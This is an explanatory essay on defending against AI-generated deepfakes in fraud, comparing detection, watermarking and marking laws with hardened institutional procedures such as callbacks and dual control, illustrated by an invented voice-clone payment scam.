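# Hardening institutional decision points or detecting AI-generated content: two responses to convincing fakes

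## How a convincing fake leads to harm

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of text, images, sound or video to produce new material of the same kind. Synthetic content is anything such software has produced or materially altered. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that falsely depicts a person or event and looks or sounds real. Courts, banks, election offices and newsrooms act every day on recordings, documents and calls. They could long assume that a familiar voice was hard to forge, but that assumption has weakened. One response is to try to identify synthetic content. The other, called hardening, is to change institutions' procedures so that a convincing fake cannot do damage on its own.

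### One phone call, four stages

An invented case shows where each response acts. A clerk in the accounts department of a furniture maker takes a call from someone who sounds like the finance manager of the firm's timber supplier. The clerk has spoken to the manager a few times, but the real manager knows nothing about this call. The caller says the supplier has changed banks and asks the clerk to update the account details before Friday's payment run.

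The fraudster first has to produce the fake, which requires a sample of the manager's voice, perhaps from a conference talk posted online. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual method. A neural network called a speaker encoder condenses the sample into a list of numbers representing how the manager sounds. An acoustic model, already trained on other speech, combines those numbers with a typed script to work out the acoustic features of the sentence, and a vocoder turns these into sound. The sample can be short because it only has to supply what is distinctive about one speaker. For a live call, the fraudster might prefer a related method called voice conversion, which keeps the words and pitch of whoever is talking but swaps in the target's voice.

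Convincing fakes are cheap to make, and a voice clone needs only a short recording. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used a low-cost web service and about four minutes of speech per person. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) cloned public figures from clips of about twelve seconds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for policymakers, many tools for making such content are free or cheap, require no expertise and can be used anonymously. Video takes more computing. Each clip that *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) made with freely available models took between 3 and 33 minutes on a single data-centre chip.

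Two of the tools for identifying synthetic content come into use at this stage. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator puts in its output so that software can recognise it later. A provenance record is cryptographically signed information about where a file came from and how people edited it. Neither helps the clerk much, because skilled users can remove watermarks, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, and a provenance record is attached to a file, while the clerk has only a voice on a call.

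The next step is delivery. According to the trade site PPC Land, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) describes a pattern in which an official-sounding email gives the payment instructions and a call in a cloned voice then backs it up. To the clerk, these look like two separate pieces of evidence, although one person sent both. At this stage, a detector (software that estimates from the content itself whether it is synthetic) would monitor the call and warn the clerk.

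The clerk has now reached a decision point, the step at which an institution acts on what it has been shown or told. Here, that step is typing a new account number into the supplier's record. Hardening changes the rules for that step. The furniture maker might require an out-of-band check, which confirms a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. The clerk would hang up and ring the supplier on the number in the original contract, without having to judge whether the voice was real. The company might also add dual control, a rule that no single person can both start and approve the change. The law firm Hogan Lovells recommends both measures to companies in its commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also advises them to treat voice, video and email as untrusted when a message asks for a payment or a change of supplier details.

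Friday's payment run sends the money to the fraudster, and the loss may not surface for weeks, until the supplier chases the unpaid invoice. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Sun et al., 2026) describes two real cases. In 2019, a UK energy company transferred $243,000 after a caller used an artificial voice to impersonate the chief executive of its parent company. In January 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after a video conference with AI-generated participants. Such frauds are a form of business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.046 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

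### Would the clerk hear the difference?

People probably can't reliably tell fake speech from real speech, though studies disagree about how badly they do. The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game in which each round played one clip, equally likely to be real or fake, and then told players whether they had judged it correctly. Across 1,768 players and 138 speech systems, people spotted 71.2% of the fakes, against 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. The overall rate barely changed, but the newer figure averages over old and new systems. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to rent.

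The larger change was in how people heard real speech. In 2021 players recognised 72.7% of authentic clips as authentic; in 2026 they recognised 64.1%. Müller and Choong read this as growing distrust of recordings in general. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. Some of the fall may instead reflect different clips, since the 2026 game took part of its real speech from collections that did not exist in 2021. If the distrust is real, it adds to what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. A finance manager who ordered a dubious change of account could later claim that someone had cloned the voice on the recording.

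In other experiments, listeners performed closer to chance. Lavan and colleagues found that people labelled 58% of voice clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they added cruder synthetic voices, the figures rose to 70% and 72%, so what people accept as human depends partly on what else they have just heard. The team had removed breaths and hesitations, which listeners might have used as cues, from all the clips. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came nearer to the clerk's situation by using scam-call scripts. Its 22 participants were right 37.5% of the time, and most of them took five of the eight human recordings for AI. With so few people and clips, the exact figure means little, and the AI voices were stock voices rather than clones.

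By contrast, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found people significantly better than chance with both voices and faces. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve earlier papers, many of which put accuracy between 60% and 80%. One exception is relevant to the clerk, who knows the manager's voice. Students who heard a clone of their own professor recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time.

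Practice helps people spot fakes a little. Müller and Choong's players, who saw the correct answer after each clip, were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to real and fake voices but not their judgments.

Trained examiners can also miss cloned voices. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three examiners who routinely do forensic voice casework in the Czech Republic. In English, the pair caught 94% of the sentences in recordings made entirely with a 2022 open-source system, but 65% of those from a 2024 commercial one. In Czech, their working language, one examiner correctly judged all 16 genuine sentences to be real but caught only 4 of the 16 cloned with the commercial system.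 The other caught all 16 clones but also called 11 of the 16 genuine sentences synthetic. Two examiners are too few to represent the profession, but their results show how a listener can catch more fakes while mistaking more real speech for fake.

Viewers often misjudge video too, correctly identifying 52.6% of generated clips and 76.0% of real ones in the study by Shykula and colleagues. All of these participants knew that some of what they heard or saw was fake. The clerk has no such warning, and so would probably do worse than they did.

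### Synthetic is one thing, unauthorised another

Even if the furniture maker bought a detector that never made a mistake, the clerk could not rely on it alone to decide whether to change the account number, because calls to an accounts department differ in two independent ways.

| | The supplier authorised the change | The supplier did not authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human voice** | The finance manager calls about a new bank | An impostor calls, or a dishonest employee of the supplier |
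| **Synthetic voice** | A finance manager who has lost the power of speech calls through a device | The fraudster calls with a cloned voice |

The detector sorts these calls by whether the voice is synthetic (the rows), but the clerk needs them sorted by whether the caller is honest (the columns). Honest callers may also use synthetic voices. Lavan and colleagues describe speech devices for people who can no longer speak, some of which use a clone of the owner's former voice. A firm that refused every synthetic voice would turn these people away.

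Human impostors cause far more of the financial losses than AI does, since a lookalike email address and a plausible story are enough to fool a victim. Of the $3.046 billion lost to business email compromise in 2025, the FBI linked about $30 million, or 1%, to AI, according to the law firm Adams and Reese in *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*. The true share is likely higher, because a victim fooled by a clone does not know to report it, and the FBI said its AI figures could be too low, as iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But even if the share were twenty times as large, about four-fifths of the losses would have involved no AI.

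Whether a voice sounds like the right person is a further question that tends to get confused with these. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a finding that people took voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. That number matches one in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) for how often listeners judged that a clone and a real recording were the same person's voice. It is easily misread as the rate at which people fail to notice AI. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners in the same study correctly identified the AI voices about 60% of the time.

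Even without AI, a voice that sounds right is weak proof of identity. Tang and Groh played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person had spoken both. When both recordings were real, listeners said yes to only 69% of the pairs from one person on different occasions, and to 26% of the pairs from two different people. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes to 59% of the pairs. Most listeners did not recognise the speakers, and earlier research suggests that people do better with voices they know. A clerk who has spoken to a supplier a few times falls somewhere between a stranger and someone who knows the voice well.

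Forensic comparison is open to the same confusion, even when a skilled examiner does it. The examiner reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a recording's observed features if the suspect spoke, divided by their probability if someone else did. A ratio above 1 favours the suspect as the speaker. In the casework exercise that Malinka and colleagues set one of their examiners, the four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four full clones from the commercial system received 14.9 and 32.7, well within that range, and the examiner flagged neither as synthetic despite instructions to consider the possibility. The calculation worked as designed, since a clone is built to resemble its source, but it does not test whether a human was speaking.

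Hardening instead starts from the question of whether anyone's voice should be enough to change bank details. Calling the supplier back on a known number stops both the voice clone and the human impostor, and lets through the manager who uses a speech device. The callback fails if the fraudster also controls the supplier's phone line or if a dishonest employee of the supplier answers, and it delays every honest change. Hardening can also protect people only where an institution makes a decision, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* points to material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, that does harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic.

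### Four positions

The first position is to identify fakes with detectors, watermarks and provenance records. Siwei Lyu, a co-author of the survey of AI voices, argues along these lines in the University at Buffalo's *Deepfakes Are Getting Harder To Detect—and More Dangerous*, where he expects human judgment to give way to signed media and forensic software. The second position, hardening, is to assume that fakes will get through and redesign decision points so that the fakes achieve nothing, as Hogan Lovells' advice on supplier details would do.

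Some would combine the two responses by treating a detector's warning or a missing provenance record as one signal within a hardened procedure, perhaps as a reason to hold a payment for a second look. The last group would wait. It argues that institutions dealt with forgers and impostors long before generative AI and should not rebuild their procedures until there is evidence that the existing ones fail. The FBI's 1% figure supports waiting, but it is unclear how many victims ever learn that they heard a clone.

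## The case for identifying synthetic content

Supporters of identification want software that alerts people when they are hearing a cloned voice, ideally before anyone sends money. Some build detectors. Others work for AI companies that mark what their models produce, or for legislatures that now require that marking.

### One check for everyone who sees the fake

The case for identifying synthetic content rests first on scale. A large platform receives far more uploads than its staff could review, so software has to do most of the checking. Platforms already recognise known child abuse images and extremist videos by their hashes, short digital fingerprints that help software match copies of a file. One shared database of extremist material held more than 2.3 million hashes by early 2024, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues,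 2026). In 2023 the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports received a million reports in a single day because of one viral meme, and coped only because software could group the copies. Generative AI undermines this method because a criminal can now make a million different images instead of copying one, and new images don't match any stored hash.

Kelley and colleagues held workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. The specialists expected attackers to have the advantage at first and defenders to catch up later by using generative AI themselves to find harmful material. This is a forecast, and four of the paper's five authors work at Google, which runs platforms that host user uploads. Still, it is hard to see how anything but software could sort so many uploads.

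Supporters also point to people who face fakes without an institution to protect them. A voter who sees a clip on a phone, or a parent who gets a call in a child's voice, has no accounts department with a callback rule, but a label or warning could reach them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a POLITICO report in which Ashley Casovan, who works on AI governance at the privacy association IAPP, described the change as a move from an educated guess to a verified symbol. A label helps less when a teenager's classmates share a nude they already know is fake, but detection can still help if the platform uses it to find and remove copies.

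Labels also take up none of the recipient's time, unlike callbacks, and the company that runs the generator bears the expense of marking. That expense seems small. Anthropic reports in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that watermarking has a negligible effect on the speed of its Claude models and no effect on their price. Marking may still cause problems for honest users. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate a release could find that it carries an AI mark.

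### What a trained detector learns

Most detectors are classifiers, software that learns to tell authentic items from synthetic ones by training on many labeled examples of each. A neural network gives every item a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until synthetic items tend to score high and authentic ones low. The operator then picks a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

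Researchers have worked out some of the cues that detection networks learn on their own. Many image generators compute a small, compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it. The enlarging step repeats the same arithmetic across the whole frame and can leave a faint, regular grid. The eye misses this grid, but software can reveal it by breaking the image down into spatial frequencies. A generated picture also lacks the particular noise that a camera's sensor leaves in a photograph. In cloned speech, the vocoder rebuilds a full sound wave from a much less detailed description and gets some of the fine timing and high frequencies slightly wrong. Generated video also has errors between frames, such as an earring that changes shape as the head turns.

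Written text has no sensor noise or sound wave, so text classifiers look for habits of style. Anthropic gives two examples: AI models overuse the word "quietly" and often use the sentence pattern "this isn't X, it's Y".

A classifier does not need the cooperation of whoever made the fake, so it can be used on the output of a criminal's private model. But it is trained to detect traces left by the generators in its training set, and a newer generator may leave different ones. It can also learn incidental differences between the real and fake examples. If every authentic photo in the training set was a JPEG and every fake a PNG, it may only have learnt to tell file formats apart.

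### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a trace deliberately added to content. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. Often several tokens would work equally well. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Text watermarking hides a pattern in these choices.

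The "green list" scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, is the easiest to follow. For each new token, the software does three things:

1. It combines the preceding token with a secret key to set the starting point of a random number generator.
2. It uses the random numbers to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ.
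3. It raises the probability of every green token a little, and the model then picks a token as usual.

Anyone checking the text later needs the key but not the model. The checker rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many of the T tokens are green. Call that count G. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green at a rate of about γ, which gives γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that average:

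z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

If half the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.5), an unmarked passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, should contain about 100 green tokens. If the checker finds 130, then z = (130 − 100)/√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested treating a text as watermarked when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts.

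Short passages give weaker evidence. With the same 65% share of green tokens, z would be 6.0 for 400 tokens but only 2.1 for 50. Roughly one in sixty unmarked texts scores 2.1 or higher.

Editing weakens the signal quickly because each replaced word can spoil two positions, its own and the next one, whose green list depended on the old word. If someone replaces a quarter of the words in the 200-token passage at random, the expected count falls from 130 to about 117, and z to about 2.4. If each list depended on the previous four tokens, which makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out and forge, z would fall to about 1. OpenAI reported that the detection rate for its own text watermark dropped to 17% once 25% of the words had changed, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

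Raising the odds of green tokens also slightly changes what the model writes. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, critics complained that the European rules behind it would make AI prose worse. The complaint has some merit for green-list watermarks but less for the scheme Anthropic chose, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the source of randomness. Schemes of this kind go back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

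Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The model draws several candidate tokens at its ordinary probabilities. A key and the preceding tokens determine a set of random-looking scores for each candidate. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament, where the higher score wins each match, and the winner goes into the text. Across many possible keys, each token wins about as often as the model would have picked it anyway. But the winners' scores are higher than chance would produce, and a checker with the key can detect this.

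Anthropic recounts that Google tried this on part of the traffic to its Gemini models and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 200 tokens, according to a Euractiv report that Uuk summarises.

No watermarking scheme can mark a word when only one word is correct. For example, only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker signal than essays. A detected watermark indicates only that Claude probably handled the text at some point, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words for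 the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark, even if a person wrote the original.

### Marks in pictures and sound

Images and audio offer far more room to hide a signal. A photograph has millions of pixel values, and many of them can shift slightly without anyone noticing. Designers usually train two neural networks together, one to encode a signal through small changes to the image and the other to read it back. Between these two steps, the training software crops, compresses and resizes the image, so the networks learn a signal that survives those changes. Training also penalizes visible changes to keep the signal hidden. Google's SynthID for images works in roughly this way. For audio, Google's engineers turned the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment, hid the signal there and converted the result back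 into sound.

OpenAI began adding the SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the watermark as a backup for the signed provenance record attached to each file. The record holds more information, but a screenshot can remove it, while the watermark is more likely to survive. OpenAI also runs a free public checker for both signals. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them.

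A watermark becomes more useful as more generators adopt it. Massin (2026) writes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has partnered on its SynthID watermark with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI. ElevenLabs matters for the clerk's case because it sells voice cloning.

### What the law now requires

Voluntary marking covers only the companies that want to take part. By the end of 2026, the European Union, California and China had all made some marking compulsory.

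| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force since** | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| **Generators must** | Mark output so that machines can recognise it | Embed a hidden mark, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool | Add visible labels and hidden metadata |
| **Covers text** | Yes | No | Yes |
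| **Platforms must** | Nothing, if they only host other people's content | Show users provenance data, from January 2027 | Check uploads and label them |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who develop generative systems, to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers, who use the systems, must visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The labelling rules are lighter for art and satire, and text under human editorial control is exempt from them.

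Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but legislators gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market. They granted the extension in the Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted on 8 July (according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator). A provider that does not mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

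The Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out concrete measures for meeting these requirements. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, judged the code adequate in July. The law firm Reed Smith cautions that signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, although regulators may count it in a company's favour when they set a fine. Its timeline gives providers until 2 February 2027 to have an interoperable way to detect watermarks. Without one, a newsroom would have to try each company's checker in turn.

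Some of the gaps in the European rules are deliberate. According to Reed Smith, the Commission's final guidelines exempt translations, source code, short outputs and exchanges between machines from marking. They also exempt open-source components, including models published without a finished product around them. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so an ex-partner who posts a deepfake out of spite has no duty under Article 50 to label it. Fraudsters who use AI professionally do have that duty, but they are unlikely to comply.

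California legislators postponed the start of the state's AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. The act covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. The state can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The amendment that delayed the act also added duties for platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and phones from 2028. These makers must let buyers embed provenance information in what they record.

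China requires the most of platforms. Under its labelling measures, a platform must check each upload for the hidden metadata and label the item as synthetic if it finds it. If there is no metadata but the user declares the item synthetic, the platform must label it as possibly synthetic. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform's own software detects traces of AI, the platform must label it as suspected synthetic. The measures therefore depend on classifiers as well as marks. They also let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

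### Who complies

Many companies have promised to identify synthetic content by signing the European code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and 266 had by 18 November, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The promise was a large step for the industry. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) examined 50 widely used image generators before the marking duty began and found that only a minority marked their output adequately.

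The companies' work since August has been patchy. That month, the publication Indicator tested detection tools from thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that the tools needed work. The test came within weeks of the legal deadline, so the tools may be better now.

Text watermarking lags behind image watermarking. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region, and it has extended the mark to models released before August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable for some older models when a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. In October, OpenAI announced that it would start watermarking eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, the watermark is off unless a business customer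 turns it on, so a scam email written with ChatGPT in Chicago would probably carry no mark.

Even where the mark is present, few people can check for it. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, as Rijo reports. Anthropic restricts its detector to eligible groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and some businesses. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule*, Byrne (2026) reports that Aaronson, whose proposal started this family of watermarks, said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. For text, then, the argument that identification places no burden on the recipient depends on a service that most recipients cannot yet get.

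Platforms are even less reliable. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record attached to eight social networks, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. European law still leaves such disclosure voluntary, and platforms have a commercial reason to avoid it. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told POLITICO that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. California's rule for 2027 will show whether a legal duty is enough to overcome that incentive.

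Marks also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are public, and run a version that adds no watermark. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. They add that fairly simple manipulation can remove, forge or degrade existing marks. Supporters can fairly reply that marks are worth having even if experts can evade them, since many people who make fakes use a popular app with its default settings. For the child abuse imagery, though, platforms will have to rely on hashes and classifiers.

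## The case for hardening decision points

Supporters of hardening want a defense against fakes that carry no mark and that no software flags. They want to make it impossible for the furniture maker's clerk to send money to the wrong account, even if the clerk believes every word of a fraudulent call.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a general framework for this position. It distinguishes two ways of reducing harm from AI. One is to change what AI systems can do or who can get hold of them. The other, which the paper calls adaptation, is to change the rest of society so that the same systems do less damage. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

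In this account, harm develops in five steps: developers build a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence lowers the chance that it succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

The paper's example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes an email to deceive one particular employee. A company can avoid some of these emails by keeping its staff's contact details away from criminals. It can defend itself by giving very few people access to sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones so thieves can't trust what they have stolen. At the furniture maker, ringing the supplier back would be a defence, and recalling Friday's payment would be a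 remedy.

The framework does not favour hardening over detection. Bernardi and colleagues class watermarking as a control on how models spread, but in an example about elections they list detectors and provenance records as defences, and they make no claim about which defences work best. They do give reasons to expect controls at the source to weaken. Training gets cheaper, so ever smaller groups can build capable models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic was advertising the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers release models without safeguards, and users can cheaply strip the safeguards from others. Restrictions also hinder honest users.

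Societies have adapted to dangerous technology before. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and a new attitude to drink-driving all helped. The parallel is encouraging, but seatbelts and airbags are changes to the car, so they are more like a safeguard in the AI model than a callback rule. Unlike road hazards, fraudsters also look for ways around each new precaution.

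### Defences downstream of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that the main defences against misuse must be outside AI models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that identifying misuse requires context that a model lacks. A marketer and a fraudster may request the same persuasive email, so the model has no way to distinguish them. A cloned voice reading out new bank details raises the same difficulty. Developers who grant such requests help criminals, but refusing them all blocks honest work. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the primary defences where people encounter the attack. Against phishing, they recommend email filters, browser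 warnings, operating-system protections and staff training, all developed to stop human attackers.

This argument is compatible with using software to screen incoming calls for cloned voices, since an email filter is also a detector. It counts more heavily against relying on marks that the generator adds. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Such a policy relies on a single chokepoint, and one leaked model or one cheaper training method could undo it everywhere. They compare the danger to the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s, when so many machines ran the same software that one flaw exposed them all. A shared watermark has a similar weakness, since anyone who learns to remove it can do so for the output of every company that uses it. Getting past the furniture maker's callback, by contrast,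 lets a fraudster deceive only that company.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their alternative resilience, a term they take from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. The writer Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI would change the labour market slowly, but argued that it brings risks even its developers cannot foresee, and that these justify extraordinary limits on what companies may release. In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They argue that restrictions can provide only that much delay, and that governments should use it to build resilience. They recall that the early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that the software industry responded with better patching, automated testing and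 rewards for people who reported flaws, without the public having to give up its computers.

The same reply contains two concessions. The first is that organisations' slow adoption of new technology softens AI's effect on jobs but doesn't protect against fraud, because attackers don't go through that slow process. The second is that the American government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". Resilience needs many agencies and private bodies to act together, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies by order.

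Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, raised a different challenge. He thinks the decisive question is what happens once AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so improving the systems' design can't remove them. For example, once the clerk has to call the supplier back, a perfect clone helps the fraudster no more than a mediocre one. But a more capable system might also help the fraudster take over the supplier's phone line, so this limit lasts only as long as the fraudster can't control the second channel.

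### The fraudster's sums

A fraud is worth attempting when

pV > c

where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is what the fraudster gains from a success, and c is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of prison.

Suppose the fraudster stands to gain $120,000, close to the FBI's average loss per complaint of business email compromise. The other figures here are invented. If a clerk working alone falls for one such call in five, each attempt brings in 0.2 × $120,000 = $24,000 on average. If passing as the finance manager takes $30,000 worth of research and skilled acting, the fraudster loses an average of $6,000 per attempt. If AI cuts that cost to $1,000, the fraudster makes an average of $23,000.

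AI lowers c, and a better clone may raise p as well. Hardening lowers p with checks that a convincing voice cannot satisfy, and it lowers V by making the payment reversible, so that the firm can get its money back before the fraudster spends it. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an attack hard to carry out, and deterrence by punishment, which penalizes the attacker for trying. A furniture maker can't imprison fraudsters, so most of its options are forms of denial.

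| Tool | At the furniture maker | Effect on the fraudster's sums |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent channel** | The clerk rings the number in the original contract | Lowers p |
| **Dual control** | A second employee must approve the new account | Lowers p |
| **Delay** | New details take effect after five working days | Lowers p, because the real supplier has time to object |
| **Reversibility** | The bank can recall the payment | Lowers V |
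| **Burden of proof** | The old account stays in use until the supplier proves the change | Lowers p, because doubt now counts against the caller |
| **Liability** | Whoever could have prevented the loss must bear it | None directly, but gives that party a reason to adopt the other tools |

Delay has a precedent in finance. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American markets adopted new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite them as an example of regulating a new danger once it appears. Circuit breakers also resemble hardening in that they work before anyone knows which trades were mistaken.

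Compensation is harder to classify. AI Resilience suggests insurance or compensation schemes for phishing victims. These would cover some of the furniture maker's loss, but the fraudster would keep the money, so V would not change. Full compensation could also make firms less careful, so it matters who pays for it.

The inequality applies only to people who want money. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner gains nothing that a bank can claw back. The inequality also doesn't account for fraudsters switching targets. If the furniture maker becomes a poor target, they may ring the carpet factory down the road instead, and then part of the furniture maker's benefit comes from shifting harm to the factory.

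### Three checks and one stolen password

Extra checks lower p quickly if they fail independently. Suppose the furniture maker requires three, and a fraudster can fool each of them 20% of the time. The chance of fooling all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. The average takings fall from $24,000 to $960 per attempt, just under the $1,000 cost, so the fraud is no longer profitable.

Now suppose that in 10% of attacks the fraudster has stolen the password to the clerk's work account, and that this defeats all three checks together. The clerk looks up the supplier's number in an online address book, which the fraudster has edited. The second employee approves the change on the strength of an email from the clerk, which the fraudster wrote. The system sends the supplier a notice of the change, but to an address that the fraudster has put on file. In the other 90% of attacks, the checks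 work as before. The chance of success is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072

or about 10.7%. That is thirteen times the earlier figure, and it puts the average takings back up to almost $12,900.

A fourth check of the same kind would lower the fraudster's overall chance of success only to 10.1%, since the stolen password would defeat that check too. Moving one of the existing checks out of the account's reach would be far better, for instance by taking the supplier's number from the paper contract in the filing cabinet. In the 10% of cases where the stolen password defeats the other checks, the fraudster would still have only a 20% chance of passing this one. The overall chance would fall to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 2.7%. The fraud would then bring in around $3,260 an attempt, which is still more than it costs. If the bank could also recover 90% of stolen payments, the takings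 would drop to about $330.

Real firms don't know these percentages, but they can still use the calculation to decide where to look. A firm can overcount its checks, just as the clerk might count the fraudster's email and call as two sources.

### Whether institutions have time

The case for hardening assumes that institutions can change their procedures before the fakes do serious damage. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that even a brief delay in responding may cause some permanent damage. Measures against smoking took decades after the dangers were widely understood. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor describe air traffic control as stuck with mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious costs. Such examples support their claim that AI will spread slowly through the economy, but they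 also weaken the case for relying on institutions to defend themselves. An organisation that takes ten years to adopt a useful tool may be just as slow to adopt a precaution, while a fraudster can sign up for a voice-cloning service in an afternoon.

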